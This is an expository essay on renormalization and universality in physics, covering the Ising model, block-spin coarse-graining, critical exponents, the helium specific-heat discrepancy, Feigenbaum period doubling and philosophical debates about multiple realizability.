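The first sum runs over pairs of nearest neighbours, and $J$ is the energy that favours neighbours pointing the same way. The second contains the external magnetic field $h$. At temperature $T$, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ converts temperature to energy. With no external field, the probabilities depend only on the coupling $K = J/k_BT$, which is large when the magnet is cold.

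In two or three dimensions, most spins point the same way below a critical temperature, and the material is magnetic. Above that temperature, up and down spins balance. The *correlation length* is the greatest distance at which two spins still tend to point the same way, roughly the size of the largest patches of like spins. It grows without limit as the temperature approaches the critical value. At that point, as Batterman explains, there are droplets of up spins inside droplets of down spins inside larger droplets of up spins, at every scale between the lattice spacing and the size of the sample. Although the forces still act only between neighbouring spins, no block of spins is large enough to be independent of the next one.

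Leo Kadanoff proposed a way to deal with this in 1966. He divided the lattice into blocks $b$ sites wide and replaced each block with one *block spin*, which points the way most of the spins in the block do. He then shrank the picture by a factor of $b$, so that the block spins have the original lattice spacing. Kadanoff assumed that the block spins behave approximately like an Ising magnet with new values of $K$ and $h$. The shrinking divides the correlation length, counted in lattice spacings, by $b$. Repeating the step turns a hard problem with long correlations into an easy one with short correlations, provided one can work out how the couplings change. Kenneth Wilson turned this into a systematic method of calculation in the early 1970s.

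### A chain that never stays magnetic

In one dimension, the change in the coupling can be worked out exactly. Take a long chain of spins with no external field. Instead of a majority vote, keep every second spin and sum over both possible directions of the ones between. If the spin $s$ sits between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_3$, the sum is

$$\sum_{s=\pm1} e^{Ks(\sigma_1+\sigma_3)} = 2\cosh\!\big(K(\sigma_1+\sigma_3)\big)$$

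This equals $2\cosh 2K$ if the outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct coupling $K'$ between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_3$ would make agreement $e^{2K'}$ times as likely as disagreement. The two descriptions match if $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, or equivalently

$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K$$

The remaining spins form another Ising chain, with twice the spacing and the coupling $K'$. Nothing has been approximated.

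Starting from $K = 1$, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. The correlation length, measured in units of the current spacing, falls from 3.67 to 1.84, 0.92 and 0.46. It halves at each step because the spacing doubles while the physical distance over which the original spins agree stays the same.

A coupling of zero means that the spins do not affect one another, as at infinite temperature. Every finite starting value of $K$ flows to zero, so at large enough scales the chain is magnetic only at absolute zero, where $K$ is infinite and all the spins align. At any higher temperature, this alignment breaks down because reversing every spin beyond some point takes only $2J$ of energy, however long the chain, and a long chain has many such points. Ernst Ising solved the chain in the 1920s and wrongly concluded that the model would not magnetise in three dimensions either.

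A chain can still look magnetic over a huge range of scales. At $K = 10$, each doubling of the spacing at first lowers the coupling by only 0.35, and the correlation length is about 240 million spacings, or 7 centimetres if the atoms are 0.3 nanometres apart. A piece 1 millimetre long would nearly always point one way throughout, while a chain 1 metre long would contain about seven reversals. Physicists call this change in behaviour with scale a *crossover*. Extrapolating from millimetre-long pieces would therefore give the wrong answer for a metre-long chain.

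### A critical point in two dimensions

The same step is harder on a square lattice. A removed spin now has four neighbours, and summing over its directions gives a factor of $\cosh 4K$, $\cosh 2K$ or 1, depending on how many of the four agree. A coupling between nearest neighbours cannot reproduce all three values, so one also needs a coupling between more distant pairs and another among all four spins. Further steps produce still more couplings, and their number grows without limit.

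Alexander Migdal and Kadanoff found a crude but useful shortcut in the mid-1970s. Move half the bonds on top of the other half, so that each remaining bond has strength $2K$. The spins left without bonds drop out, and the rest form a grid in which each edge has one spin in the middle, as in the chain. The exact chain calculation then gives

$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2(2K)$$

A coupling that starts at $K = 0.25$ falls to 0.22, 0.17 and then 0.11, towards independent spins, while one that starts at $K = 0.35$ rises to 0.38, 0.44 and then 0.55, towards complete agreement. A coupling of $K^* \approx 0.305$ does not change. A magnet at this fixed point looks statistically the same at every scale, as one would expect from droplets inside droplets, so $K^*$ is the approximation's estimate of the critical coupling.

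To find what happens near the critical temperature, consider a coupling that differs from $K^*$ by a small amount $t$. One step multiplies $t$ by 1.68, the slope of the recursion at the fixed point. Each step also doubles the spacing, and $1.68 = 2^{0.75}$, so one can write $t' = b^y t$ with $b = 2$ and $y \approx 0.75$. After $n$ steps, the difference has become $b^{ny}t$ and the correlation length $\xi$, in lattice spacings, is $b^n$ times shorter:

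$$\xi(t) = b^n\,\xi(b^{ny}t)$$

Stop when $b^{ny}t$ is about 1. The magnet is then far from critical, its correlation length is a few spacings, and $b^n = t^{-1/y}$. Therefore

$$\xi \propto t^{-\nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{y}$$

The number $\nu$ is a *critical exponent*, the power in the law describing how a quantity vanishes or diverges near a continuous phase transition (one that sets in without a sudden jump).

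The shortcut gives $\nu \approx 1.34$. Lars Onsager's exact 1944 solution of the two-dimensional Ising model gives $\nu = 1$ and a critical coupling of 0.441. The shortcut finds a critical point but gets both numbers badly wrong, because it discards the extra couplings that a more careful calculation would keep.

### Relevant, irrelevant and marginal couplings

A theory with many couplings can be pictured as a point in a space where each coupling is a coordinate. Coarse-graining and rescaling move the theory to another point, and repeating the step traces a path, or *flow*. Lesne argues that this shifted theorists from studying the results of one model to studying the relations among models. In practice, the flow runs only one way, because a block spin does not contain enough information to recover the spins it replaced.

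Close to a fixed point, a small change in the couplings before a step produces a proportional change after it. In general each coupling affects the others, but suitable combinations of them change independently (mathematically, these are the eigenvectors of a matrix). Each such combination $u$ obeys

$$u' = b^y u$$

The factor must have the form $b^y$ because two steps that each enlarge the scale by $b$ must have the same effect as one step that enlarges it by $b^2$. A coupling is *relevant* if $y$ is positive, so that its effect grows with scale, and *irrelevant* if $y$ is negative, so that its effect shrinks. A coupling with $y = 0$ is *marginal*. It stays the same or changes slowly, and the direction of any change depends on small corrections to the formula. In the central limit theorem, where the scale is the number of copies, the mean has $y = 1/2$, the variance has $y = 0$, and the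 third and fourth cumulants have $y = -1/2$ and $-1$.

In the Ising model, only temperature and the external field are relevant at the critical point. An experimenter therefore has to adjust both to make a magnet critical, just as the mean must be zero for repeated sums to approach the Gaussian fixed point. The other details of the lattice shift the critical point or add corrections that shrink at larger scales.

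How quickly they fade depends on $y$. For the three-dimensional Ising model, the slowest-fading irrelevant coupling has $y \approx -0.83$. If the scale increases by a factor of 1,000, that coupling falls to

$$1000^{-0.83} \approx 0.0032$$

of its original value, or about a third of 1%. Over the same range, a small deviation from the critical temperature grows almost 58,000-fold. But if the scale increases by a factor of only 10, 15% of the irrelevant coupling remains. An irrelevant detail can therefore still spoil a prediction when the gap between scales is small.

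The power counting used in effective theories is a special case, in which the fixed point is a theory whose particles do not interact. Fermi's constant $G_F$ enters low-energy predictions through $G_FE^2$. Doubling the distance of interest halves the energy $E$ and makes this product four times smaller, so $y = -2$. The square of the Higgs mass has $y = 2$ and the cosmological constant has $y = 4$, so Kaplan calls both relevant. The electromagnetic coupling $\alpha$ is marginal, so it changes only slowly with energy. At fixed points where particles or spins interact strongly, $y$ is usually not a whole number, and physicists must calculate it.

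The flow also explains how different systems can share large-scale behaviour. Batterman takes up an argument of Kadanoff's in which spins two steps apart also interact, with a strength $\lambda$ times that of nearest neighbours. Near the critical point, let $\varepsilon$ be the fractional difference between the temperature and its critical value. If the magnetisation without the extra interaction is some function $m_0(h, \varepsilon)$, then with it the magnetisation is

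$$M = A\,m_0(Bh,\, C\varepsilon)$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on $\lambda$ but the function $m_0$ does not. The extra interaction moves the starting point of the flow, but the path still leads to the same fixed point. Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a *universality class*.

On a square lattice, giving diagonal neighbours the same coupling as nearest neighbours more than doubles the critical temperature but leaves the critical exponents unchanged. But if the diagonal coupling favours opposite spins and is more than half as strong as the nearest-neighbour coupling, the cold magnet forms stripes of up and down spins instead of aligning in one direction, and it no longer belongs to the Ising class. Batterman's account covers this case, since a universality class depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetries of the ordered state.

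### Removing the cutoff

Particle physicists first used renormalization for a different purpose. Lesne traces the basic idea back more than a century, to the hydrodynamic problem of a body moving through a fluid. The body has to push some of the fluid along, so it responds to a force as if it were heavier. For a sphere, the extra mass is half the mass of the fluid it displaces. A table-tennis ball weighs 2.7 grams and displaces 33.5 grams of water, so under water it accelerates like an object of about 19 grams. As with viscosity, an engineer can measure that effective mass once and reuse it.

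In quantum field theory, adding up effects from arbitrarily short distances often gives an infinite answer, so physicists leave out effects below a chosen distance, called the *cutoff*. When they change the cutoff, they adjust the couplings so that predictions for measurable quantities stay the same. Ernst Stueckelberg and André Petermann introduced the name "renormalization group" in 1953 for the rules that connect one choice of cutoff to another.

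Whether physicists can remove the cutoff completely depends on how the couplings behave at short distances. In Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, the coupling weakens at shorter distances, as David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer found in 1973. Physicists therefore expected the predictions to approach definite limits as the cutoff distance shrank to zero. They had well-tested approximations and simulations but, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) explains, no proof that the full theory made mathematical sense without them.

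OpenAI's models have now proved that pure Yang-Mills theory, which contains the carriers of the strong force but no quarks, exists in four dimensions, meaning that it makes definite predictions with no cutoff left in them. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and a computer has checked the proof in Lean. The remaining question was whether the theorem described the right theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, found the original theorem slightly too weak to establish that. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed, but also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on.

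The proof solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is the *mass gap*, the claim that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. It was still open in late November, and on 1 December Antipov (2026) referred to an unsolved physics puzzle worth a million dollars in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*.

### When an irrelevant coupling still matters

A coupling that shrinks to zero can have a large effect if the quantity of interest involves dividing by it. Physicists call such a coupling *dangerously irrelevant*. The standard example is an Ising magnet in five dimensions. Near the critical point and with no external field, its magnetisation $m$ takes the value that minimises

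$$f = t\,m^2 + u\,m^4$$

where $t$ is the distance from the critical temperature, negative on the cold side, and $u$ is a positive coupling. The minimum on the cold side is at

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{|t|}{2u}}$$

Although $u$ is irrelevant in five dimensions, with $y = -1$, it cannot be set to zero when $t$ is negative, because $f$ would then have no minimum and the formula would give an infinite magnetisation.

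Ignoring $u$ also produces the wrong critical exponent. The temperature coupling has $y = 2$ here, so the flow leaves the critical region once the scale has grown by a factor of $|t|^{-1/2}$. Rescaling the magnetisation over that range gives $m \propto |t|^{3/4}$ if $u$ is ignored. But $u$ shrinks by a factor of $|t|^{1/2}$ over the same range. Because $m$ varies as $u^{-1/2}$, this multiplies the magnetisation by $|t|^{-1/4}$, so the correct result is $m \propto |t|^{1/2}$.

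Similar problems arise outside renormalization. Lesne lists fluids with vanishing viscosity among the cases where setting a small number to zero gives qualitatively different behaviour from letting it approach zero. A ball moving steadily through an ideal fluid with no viscosity experiences no drag if the flow around it is smooth. In a real fluid, the drag remains substantial even when the viscosity is very low. So although a negative $y$ shows that a coupling shrinks, one still has to check that the quantity of interest stays finite and well behaved when the coupling reaches zero.

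### What the method needs

Renormalization requires a notion of scale to determine which parts to group together. The Ising lattice provides one because neighbouring spins interact directly. If we shuffled the spins before averaging over blocks, each block would mix unrelated spins from all over the magnet, and patches of aligned spins would disappear from the coarse description. For many systems, including neural networks, it is much less obvious which parts count as neighbours.

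The method also works best when interactions are *local*, meaning that each part directly affects only nearby parts or that its influence falls off quickly with distance. Coarse-graining then produces new couplings that are mostly short-range too, and one can ignore all but a few of them. Long-range interactions can change the outcome. Freeman Dyson proved in 1969 that an Ising chain becomes magnetic at low temperatures if the coupling between spins falls off faster than the inverse of their distance but more slowly than the inverse square. Reversing every spin beyond some point then takes an amount of energy that grows with the length of the chain, so the argument that rules out magnetism in the ordinary chain no longer applies.

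Finally, renormalization requires a rescaling rule that makes the coarse system comparable with the original. For block spins, the rule shrinks the lattice and sets each new spin to $+1$ or $-1$. Without it, even a system that looked the same at every scale would seem to change at each step because the spacing had grown. The right rule can depend on the fixed point. For sums of random quantities, for example, dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ works for the coin tosses but not for the laser spots.

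## Universality classes and how well their predictions hold

Renormalization predicts that materials made of different parts can have the same critical exponents. Physicists had evidence of this from fluids decades before the theory existed. When water is heated in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid expands and the vapour above it grows denser until, at water's *critical point* of 647 kelvin (K), the two have the same density and the surface between them disappears. Carbon dioxide's critical point is at 304 K, the temperature of a hot summer's day.

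In 1945 Edward Guggenheim compared eight fluids, including neon, xenon, nitrogen and methane. Batterman reproduces the plot, which shows each temperature $T$ as a fraction of the fluid's critical temperature $T_c$, and each density as a fraction of its critical density $\rho_c$. On these scales all eight fluids lie on one curve. The gap between the density of the liquid, $\rho_l$, and that of the vapour, $\rho_v$, is close to

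$$\frac{\rho_l - \rho_v}{\rho_c} = 3.5\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_c}\right)^{1/3}$$

One per cent below the critical temperature, the gap is about three-quarters of the critical density.

These fluids agree so closely partly because their molecules are simple and attract one another in similar ways. Water molecules attract one another differently, and a standard formula for water has a coefficient of about 4.0 instead of 3.5. But the exponent is the same, and it also appears in magnets. In 1962 Peter Heller and George Benedek studied manganese fluoride, a crystal whose spins alternate in direction along a single axis. They found that the magnetisation of every second spin fell to zero at the critical temperature with an exponent of 0.335. Physicists call this exponent $\beta$ and now put it at 0.326 for both fluids and magnets of this kind.

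The density gap and the magnetisation are both *order parameters*, quantities that are zero on one side of a transition and non-zero on the other. In a fluid, the correlation length is the typical size of the droplets of liquid and bubbles of vapour. Near the critical point, these droplets and bubbles grow as large as the wavelength of light, and a clear fluid turns milky.

We can see why a fluid might resemble a magnet by dividing its container into small cells and counting a cell as "up" if it contains a molecule and "down" if it is empty. Because molecules attract one another, neighbouring cells tend to match, just as neighbouring spins do in the Ising model.

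### Kadanoff's hypothesis and its conditions

In 1971 Kadanoff proposed that two properties determine how a system behaves near a continuous transition: the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. Within each class, "only the names of the variables are changed". For ordinary three-dimensional materials, the hypothesis gives a short list:

| Class | Order parameter | Example | $\beta$ | $\nu$ |
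|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising | A number, positive or negative | Liquid and vapour | 0.326 | 0.630 |
| XY | An arrow in a plane | Superfluid helium | 0.349 | 0.672 |
| Heisenberg | An arrow in space | Magnets with no preferred axis | 0.369 | 0.712 |

A model's universality class depends on the symmetry it has at large scales. Hasenbusch (2025), in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling in the three-dimensional XY universality class*, simulated arrows restricted to 12 evenly spaced directions, which takes less computing than letting them point anywhere in the plane. At the critical point the restriction is an irrelevant coupling with $y \approx -11.8$, so each doubling of the scale makes it more than 3,500 times weaker, and the model belongs to the XY class. With only four directions, however, the model is equivalent to two separate Ising magnets.

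Dimension and symmetry do not guarantee that a transition is continuous. Dissolving the lighter isotope helium-3 in ordinary helium lowers the temperature of the superfluid transition, but the transition stays continuous until about two-thirds of the atoms are helium-3. Beyond that point, cooling makes the mixture separate abruptly into two liquids, and Kadanoff's hypothesis no longer applies, even though the symmetry is the same.

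The range of the forces also helps determine a system's universality class (Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues, 2006, *The critical exponents of the superfluid transition in 4He*). In three dimensions, a force counts as short-range for the Ising class if its energy falls off faster than about the inverse fifth power of distance. The energy of attraction between neutral molecules falls off as the inverse sixth power, so ordinary fluids qualify.

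Impurities can also change the class. In 1974 Brooks Harris found a simple test for randomly scattered impurities that make the local critical temperature vary from place to place. Averaged over a region as wide as the correlation length $\xi$, this variation is proportional to $\xi^{-3/2}$. The system's distance from its critical temperature is proportional to $\xi^{-1/\nu}$. As $\xi$ grows, the impurities become negligible only if the variation shrinks faster than the distance, which requires $3\nu > 2$. In the Ising class $3\nu$ is 1.89, so impurities matter, and a diluted Ising magnet has a $\nu$ of about 0.68 instead of 0.63. In the XY class $3\nu$ is 2.015, so superfluid helium narrowly meets the condition.

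Experiments on helium in porous materials support the test and show its limits. In pure helium, the density of the superfluid part of the liquid vanishes with an exponent of 0.67. In 1988 Moses Chan and colleagues found the same value in Vycor, a porous glass, but 0.81 in an aerogel, whose strands form structures much larger than a single pore. Harris's argument assumes that impurities in different places are independent, which is not true in the aerogel. *4He in Nanoporous Media* (2022) reports an exponent of 1 in a glass called Gelsil, in two samples and at every pressure tested. The paper interprets this as the behaviour of a four-dimensional system, with quantum fluctuations over time supplying the extra dimension. The exponent depends on the material around the helium, even though the helium atoms are the same in all these experiments.

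### How well the Ising numbers agree

*Conformal bootstrap* (Rychkov, 2025) compares four ways of finding two exponents of the three-dimensional Ising class. The exponent of the correlation length is $\nu$. The exponent $\eta$ describes how correlations fade with distance $r$ at the critical temperature, in proportion to $1/r^{1+\eta}$. Digits in brackets give the uncertainty in the last digits, so 0.63(1) means 0.63 ± 0.01.

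| Method | $\eta$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 0.04(1) | 0.63(1) |
| Renormalization | 0.0362(6) | 0.6292(5) |
| Monte Carlo | 0.03627(10) | 0.63002(10) |
| Conformal bootstrap | 0.036297612(48) | 0.62997097(12) |

Monte Carlo calculations simulate a lattice of spins by generating random arrangements with the correct probabilities. The *conformal bootstrap* instead works without a lattice, from the assumption that a critical system looks the same after any change of scale and after any distortion that preserves angles. Each local quantity, such as the spin or the energy, then has correlations that fall off as a fixed power of distance. The method also assumes that two nearby quantities can be replaced by a sum of single ones. To work out how quantities at four points are related, one can pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, or pair 2 with 3 and 1 with 4. Both pairings must give the same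 answer. A computer tries possible values of the powers and rules out those that make agreement impossible. For the Ising class, this leaves a tiny region of allowed values, from which $\eta$ and $\nu$ follow.

The only physical inputs to this calculation are the dimension, the symmetry and the number of relevant quantities, so its agreement with simulated lattices strongly supports Kadanoff's hypothesis as a claim about models. In *Benchmarking the Ising Universality Class in 3 ≤ d < 4 dimensions*, Bonanno, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to fractional dimensions, which exist only in mathematics, and again found very good agreement.

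The evidence that real materials behave this way is much less precise. The bootstrap gives $\nu$ to about 2 parts in 10 million, while experiments give it to 1.6%. Rychkov describes the experimental values as a rough summary of measurements, about 20 years old, on fluids, liquid mixtures and magnets with a single preferred axis. These measurements can distinguish the Ising value of $\nu$ from the XY value of 0.672, but they are not precise enough to distinguish the classes by $\eta$, which is 0.036 for Ising and 0.038 for XY.

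Gravity is a large part of the difficulty. A fluid near its critical point is so easy to compress that its own weight makes it denser at the bottom. In a sample of xenon just 1 millimetre high, this distorts the results within about one part in 10,000 of the critical temperature (Lipa, Nissen and colleagues, 2003, *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point*). Further from the critical temperature, irrelevant couplings still affect the results. In the Ising class, their leading effect is proportional to the fractional distance from the critical temperature raised to the power 0.52. This factor is 0.008 at one part in 10,000 and 0.09 at one part in 100. Together, gravity and these couplings leave experimenters only a narrow temperature range in which to measure a pure power law.

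### The helium discrepancy

Liquid helium allows a much stricter test. Below 2.18 K it becomes a *superfluid*, which flows without viscosity. Its order parameter is a quantum wave with a size and a phase, and one can draw these as the length and direction of an arrow in a plane, which puts the transition in the XY class. (Helium also has an ordinary critical point between liquid and vapour, at 5.2 K, which belongs to the Ising class.)

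Early measurements were too coarse to distinguish the two classes, because their exponents are so similar. Batterman reproduces data from Kadanoff's 1971 paper, in which $\beta$ is 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, 0.359 for superfluid helium and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model. Batterman places all of them in one class because the values agree within experimental error. The modern values for the two classes, 0.326 and 0.349, differ by 7%, less than the spread within that table.

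Helium is suitable for precise work because it is extremely pure, barely compresses near the transition and, as a superfluid, has almost no temperature differences within it. The remaining problem on Earth is that pressure increases with depth, which changes the transition temperature by 1.3 millionths of a degree per centimetre. Limiting this variation to a billionth of a degree would require a layer about 10 micrometres thick. But a billionth of a degree from the transition, the correlation length is a few tenths of a millimetre, so a layer that thin would no longer behave like bulk helium.

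Lipa and colleagues avoided this by flying their experiment on the space shuttle in 1992. A copper sphere held the helium, and thermometers made from a magnetic salt could resolve less than a billionth of a degree. The team applied small pulses of heat and recorded how much the temperature rose each time, to within 2 billionths of a degree of the transition. This gave the specific heat $C$, which they fitted with

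$$C = \frac{A}{\alpha}\,|t|^{-\alpha}\left(1 + a\,|t|^{\Delta} + b\,|t|^{2\Delta}\right) + B$$

Here $t$ is the fractional distance from the transition temperature, $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ are universal, and $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants specific to helium. The result was $\alpha = -0.0127(3)$.

An exponent so close to zero is hard to measure. As $|t|$ falls from 0.01 to $5 \times 10^{-10}$, the factor $|t|^{0.0127}$ falls only from 0.94 to 0.76. With an exponent of 0.0151 it would fall from 0.93 to 0.72, and adjusting $A$ and $B$ can offset most of that difference.

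When Lipa and colleagues published, their result lay between two theoretical estimates, $-0.0113(10)$ and $-0.0146(8)$. Three years later, Campostrini and colleagues obtained $-0.0151(3)$ by combining much larger simulations with long series expansions. They judged any value above $-0.014$ highly unlikely. Later calculations agree with theirs. *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly* (Rychkov, 2020) reviews a bootstrap calculation that took about a million hours of processor time. The table uses $\alpha = 2 - 3\nu$ to convert between the two exponents.

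| Source | Method | $\nu$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipa and colleagues | Measurement in orbit | 0.6709(1) | −0.0127(3) |
| Campostrini and colleagues | Simulation and series | 0.6717(1) | −0.0151(3) |
| Calculation reviewed by Rychkov | Conformal bootstrap | 0.67175(10) | −0.0153(3) |
| Hasenbusch | Simulation | 0.67172(2) | −0.0152(1) |

The measured and calculated values of $\nu$ differ by only about 0.1%, but that is eight times the experiment's stated error. A discrepancy of this size would be too small to detect in the fluids and magnets of the Ising class.

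An error in the calculated exponent is now unlikely. Rychkov points out that bootstrap errors differ in kind from those of simulations. Adding more consistency conditions can only shrink the allowed region, which already excludes the measured value. The remaining explanations are a mistake in the experiment or its analysis, or a physical effect in helium that the XY model omits.

The disagreement with the calculations could plausibly come from the data analysis. An earlier analysis of the same flight gave $\alpha = -0.0105(4)$, so the revision changed the result by 0.0022, nearly as much as the remaining 0.0024 difference from the calculations. Hasenbusch gives an example of a good fit that misleads. A formula fitted one set of simulated data well and gave $\eta = 0.03863(5)$, but this differed from the final value by about nine times its apparent error because the formula omitted a correction.

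Other helium measurements complicate this explanation. The superfluid density should vanish with an exponent equal to $\nu$, and Lipa and colleagues cite a value of 0.6705(6), obtained on the ground from the speed of temperature waves. This value is also below the calculated one, by twice its error, which is weak evidence by itself, but the measurement did not use the specific heat. Measurements at other pressures and with some helium-3 added gave values of $\alpha$ near $-0.025$, although universality requires the same exponent everywhere along the transition line. These older values differ from the calculations in the opposite direction, so the discrepancies together do not suggest a single missing effect.

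Other proposals are more radical. *Interpretation of experimental data near lambda-transition point in liquid helium* adds a logarithmic correction to the specific heat, which changes the fitted exponent. But the same paper favours a logarithmic specific heat for the three-dimensional Ising model, which conflicts with the $\alpha$ of 0.110 derived from the bootstrap. In *Quantum critical properties of Bose-Hubbard models*, Sanders and Holthaus (2019) calculated $\beta$ for quantum particles hopping on a flat lattice, a system that should belong to the same class as helium. They found roughly the expected 0.349 on a square lattice but 0.332(1) on a triangular one. If this difference were real, the exponent would depend on the number of neighbours and universality would fail. But they extrapolated from series with only about ten terms, so an extrapolation error seems more likely.

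Hasenbusch, writing in 2025, saw little room for doubt about the calculated value and wanted someone to reanalyse the experiment or do a new one. Lipa and colleagues had warned that the experiment was unlikely to be repeated soon because of its cost. For now, the most precise test of universality in a real material disagrees with the theory by a small amount that nobody has explained.

### What physicists still have to measure

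Universality doesn't predict critical temperatures. Water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponents, but water's critical temperature is more than twice carbon dioxide's on the absolute scale. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (Duminil-Copin, 2022) gives a similar range for magnets, from slightly over 100 °C for certain alloys to 770 °C for iron.

This limits what an exponent alone can predict. Suppose a chemist measures the density gap of carbon dioxide 1 K below its critical temperature and wants to predict the gap at 0.1 K below. With $\beta = 0.326$, the gap should shrink by a factor of 2.1. But if the chemist's value for the critical temperature is 0.05 K too high, the two points are really 0.95 K and 0.05 K below it, and the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.6. The predicted gap is then 23% too large because of a small error in the critical temperature,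 which universality does not provide.

*Amplitudes*, the coefficients in front of the power laws, also differ between materials, as the 3.5 and 4.0 in the density formulas show, but certain ratios of amplitudes are universal. For example, the coefficient $A$ above the transition divided by the one below should be the same for helium and every other member of the XY class. Lipa and colleagues measured this ratio in helium as 1.053(2), in good agreement with theory.

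The width of the region where the power law holds is not universal either, because it depends on the initial strength of the irrelevant couplings. In some materials the region is too narrow for laboratory experiments to show the exponents of the material's class. Experiments on helium show critical behaviour over many powers of ten in temperature, but in an ordinary metallic superconductor such as aluminium, the region is typically narrower than a billionth of the critical temperature. Experiments on such metals instead find the exponents of *mean-field theory*, which replaces the varying influence of each particle's neighbours with an average and gives $\beta = 1/2$.

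### Predicting the next threshold

There is a kind of universality that does predict where a change will happen. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum studied simple rules such as

$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1 - x_n)$$

which biologists use as a rough model of an animal population from one year to the next. For $r$ just below 3, the population settles to a constant value. Above 3, it alternates between two values. At $r = 3.4495$ the cycle lengthens to four years, at 3.5441 to eight and at 3.5644 to sixteen. The doublings come faster and faster until, at about 3.5699, the population becomes chaotic and never repeats.

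Each interval between thresholds is shorter than the previous one by a factor that approaches 4.669. From the thresholds at 3.4495 and 3.5441, one can therefore estimate the next:

$$3.5441 + \frac{3.5441 - 3.4495}{4.669} \approx 3.5644$$

Adding up all the remaining intervals also gives an estimate of 3.5699 for the start of chaos, before any chaos has appeared.

Feigenbaum found the same constant for other rules whose graph has a single smooth hump, and explained it with renormalization. Applying the rule twice and rescaling gives another rule of the same general shape, and repeating this leads to a fixed point. Only one coupling is relevant at that fixed point, and each step multiplies it by 4.669. Lanford published a computer-assisted proof in 1982. The value 4.669 requires the top of the hump to be approximately a parabola. If the top is flatter and follows a fourth power, the constant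 is about 7.28.

Heated fluids were a demanding test because they obey equations far more complicated than Feigenbaum's rule. In a small box heated from below, fluid circulates in rolls. With stronger heating, the rolls begin to oscillate, and the period of the oscillation can then double several times. In 1981, Marzio Giglio and colleagues measured a ratio of 4.3 ± 0.8 in water. A year later, Albert Libchaber and colleagues measured 4.4 ± 0.1 in mercury, using a magnetic field to suppress other kinds of motion.

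The mercury result is below 4.669 by nearly three times its stated error. But 4.669 is the limit that the ratios approach after many doublings, and both experiments could follow only about four because each interval is almost five times shorter than the last. Early ratios can differ from the limit even in Feigenbaum's own example, where the first is 4.75. The experiments support the prediction to within about 10%.

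Using the constant to predict a threshold also requires observing at least two earlier ones, and the theory does not predict where the first will occur. The sequence may stop if the fluid starts to move in a new way, which is why the mercury experiment needed its magnet.

### What mathematicians have proved

The strongest proofs of universality for the Ising model are in two dimensions. Onsager's solution gave exponents for one lattice with one kind of interaction, but did not show that other lattices share them. In 2012, Dmitry Chelkak and Stanislav Smirnov proved that the critical Ising model has the same large-scale limit on a broad family of flat lattices. The same year, Alessandro Giuliani, Rafael Greenblatt and Vieri Mastropietro proved that adding weak interactions beyond nearest neighbours leaves some of the model's large-scale behaviour unchanged.

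In the early 1980s, Michael Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich proved that above four dimensions the large-scale fluctuations of a critical Ising magnet are Gaussian, much as in the central limit theorem. Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin extended the result to four dimensions in 2021.

Three dimensions, where most of the experiments are, is the hardest case. The bootstrap gives rigorous limits on the exponents only if its assumptions are true, and in 2020 Rychkov noted that nobody had derived those assumptions from the basic principles of statistical mechanics. In 2025 Rychkov also listed as an open problem whether the Ising class is the only one with its dimension, symmetry and number of relevant quantities. The bootstrap allows a tiny region that contains the Ising values and a much larger region that further conditions have reduced but not eliminated. The larger region may disappear as researchers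 add more conditions, or it may break up into small regions, each containing a new theory that shares those three properties with the Ising class. In that case, the three properties would not be enough to fix the exponents.

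## Why the details drop out: competing explanations

Physicists can calculate the Ising exponents to many digits, but philosophers still disagree about why fluids and magnets share them. Their debate takes up a puzzle about psychology and other sciences of large-scale things. In *Special sciences* (1997), Jerry Fodor found it mysterious that "unimaginably complicated to-ings and fro-ings of bits and pieces" at the smallest scale should ever produce stable large-scale regularities.

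The puzzle concerns *multiple realizability*. A large-scale property is multiply realizable if systems with different microscopic details can have it. Pressure is an example. At the same temperature, helium atoms move about three times as fast as argon atoms and have a tenth of the mass, yet equal numbers of them in equal boxes exert the same pressure. This case is easy to explain, because the pressure depends on the average energy of the atoms, which is the same in both gases.

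Fodor thought that psychology might have no such common factor. In *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, Woodward takes Fodor to mean that very different creatures could obey the same psychological laws without sharing anything that explains why, which would be a massive coincidence. Loewer, in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, considers a version of Fodor's view on which the laws of psychology are simply further facts about the world. This answers the puzzle in a sense, but Loewer finds it immensely implausible.

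Lawrence Shapiro and Thomas Polger doubt that multiple realizability is common. They discuss experiments in which surgeons rerouted ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see but did worse on some fine visual tasks, so Shapiro and Polger deny that the two kinds of brain realize the same property. Woodward replies that this standard is too strict. Water and oil differ in viscosity but obey the same flow equations, and the ferrets' success at the other tasks still needs explaining. Part of the explanation is that the rewired hearing area develops columns of cells like those in the normal visual area.

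### Stability or shared features

Batterman separates the question of why one rainbow has its particular colours and spacing from the question of why the same pattern appears in different showers. The size and shape of the raindrops may answer the first, but even a complete list of such explanations, one for each rainbow, would not answer the second. Batterman thinks an explanation of critical exponents must show why they stay the same when the microscopic details change, and why they depend only on dimension and symmetry. Renormalization does both by showing which systems flow to the same fixed point.

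Batterman draws on the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer big enough to solve the quantum equations for an entire material. The computer might produce the right exponent, but physicists would still not understand why that exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry.

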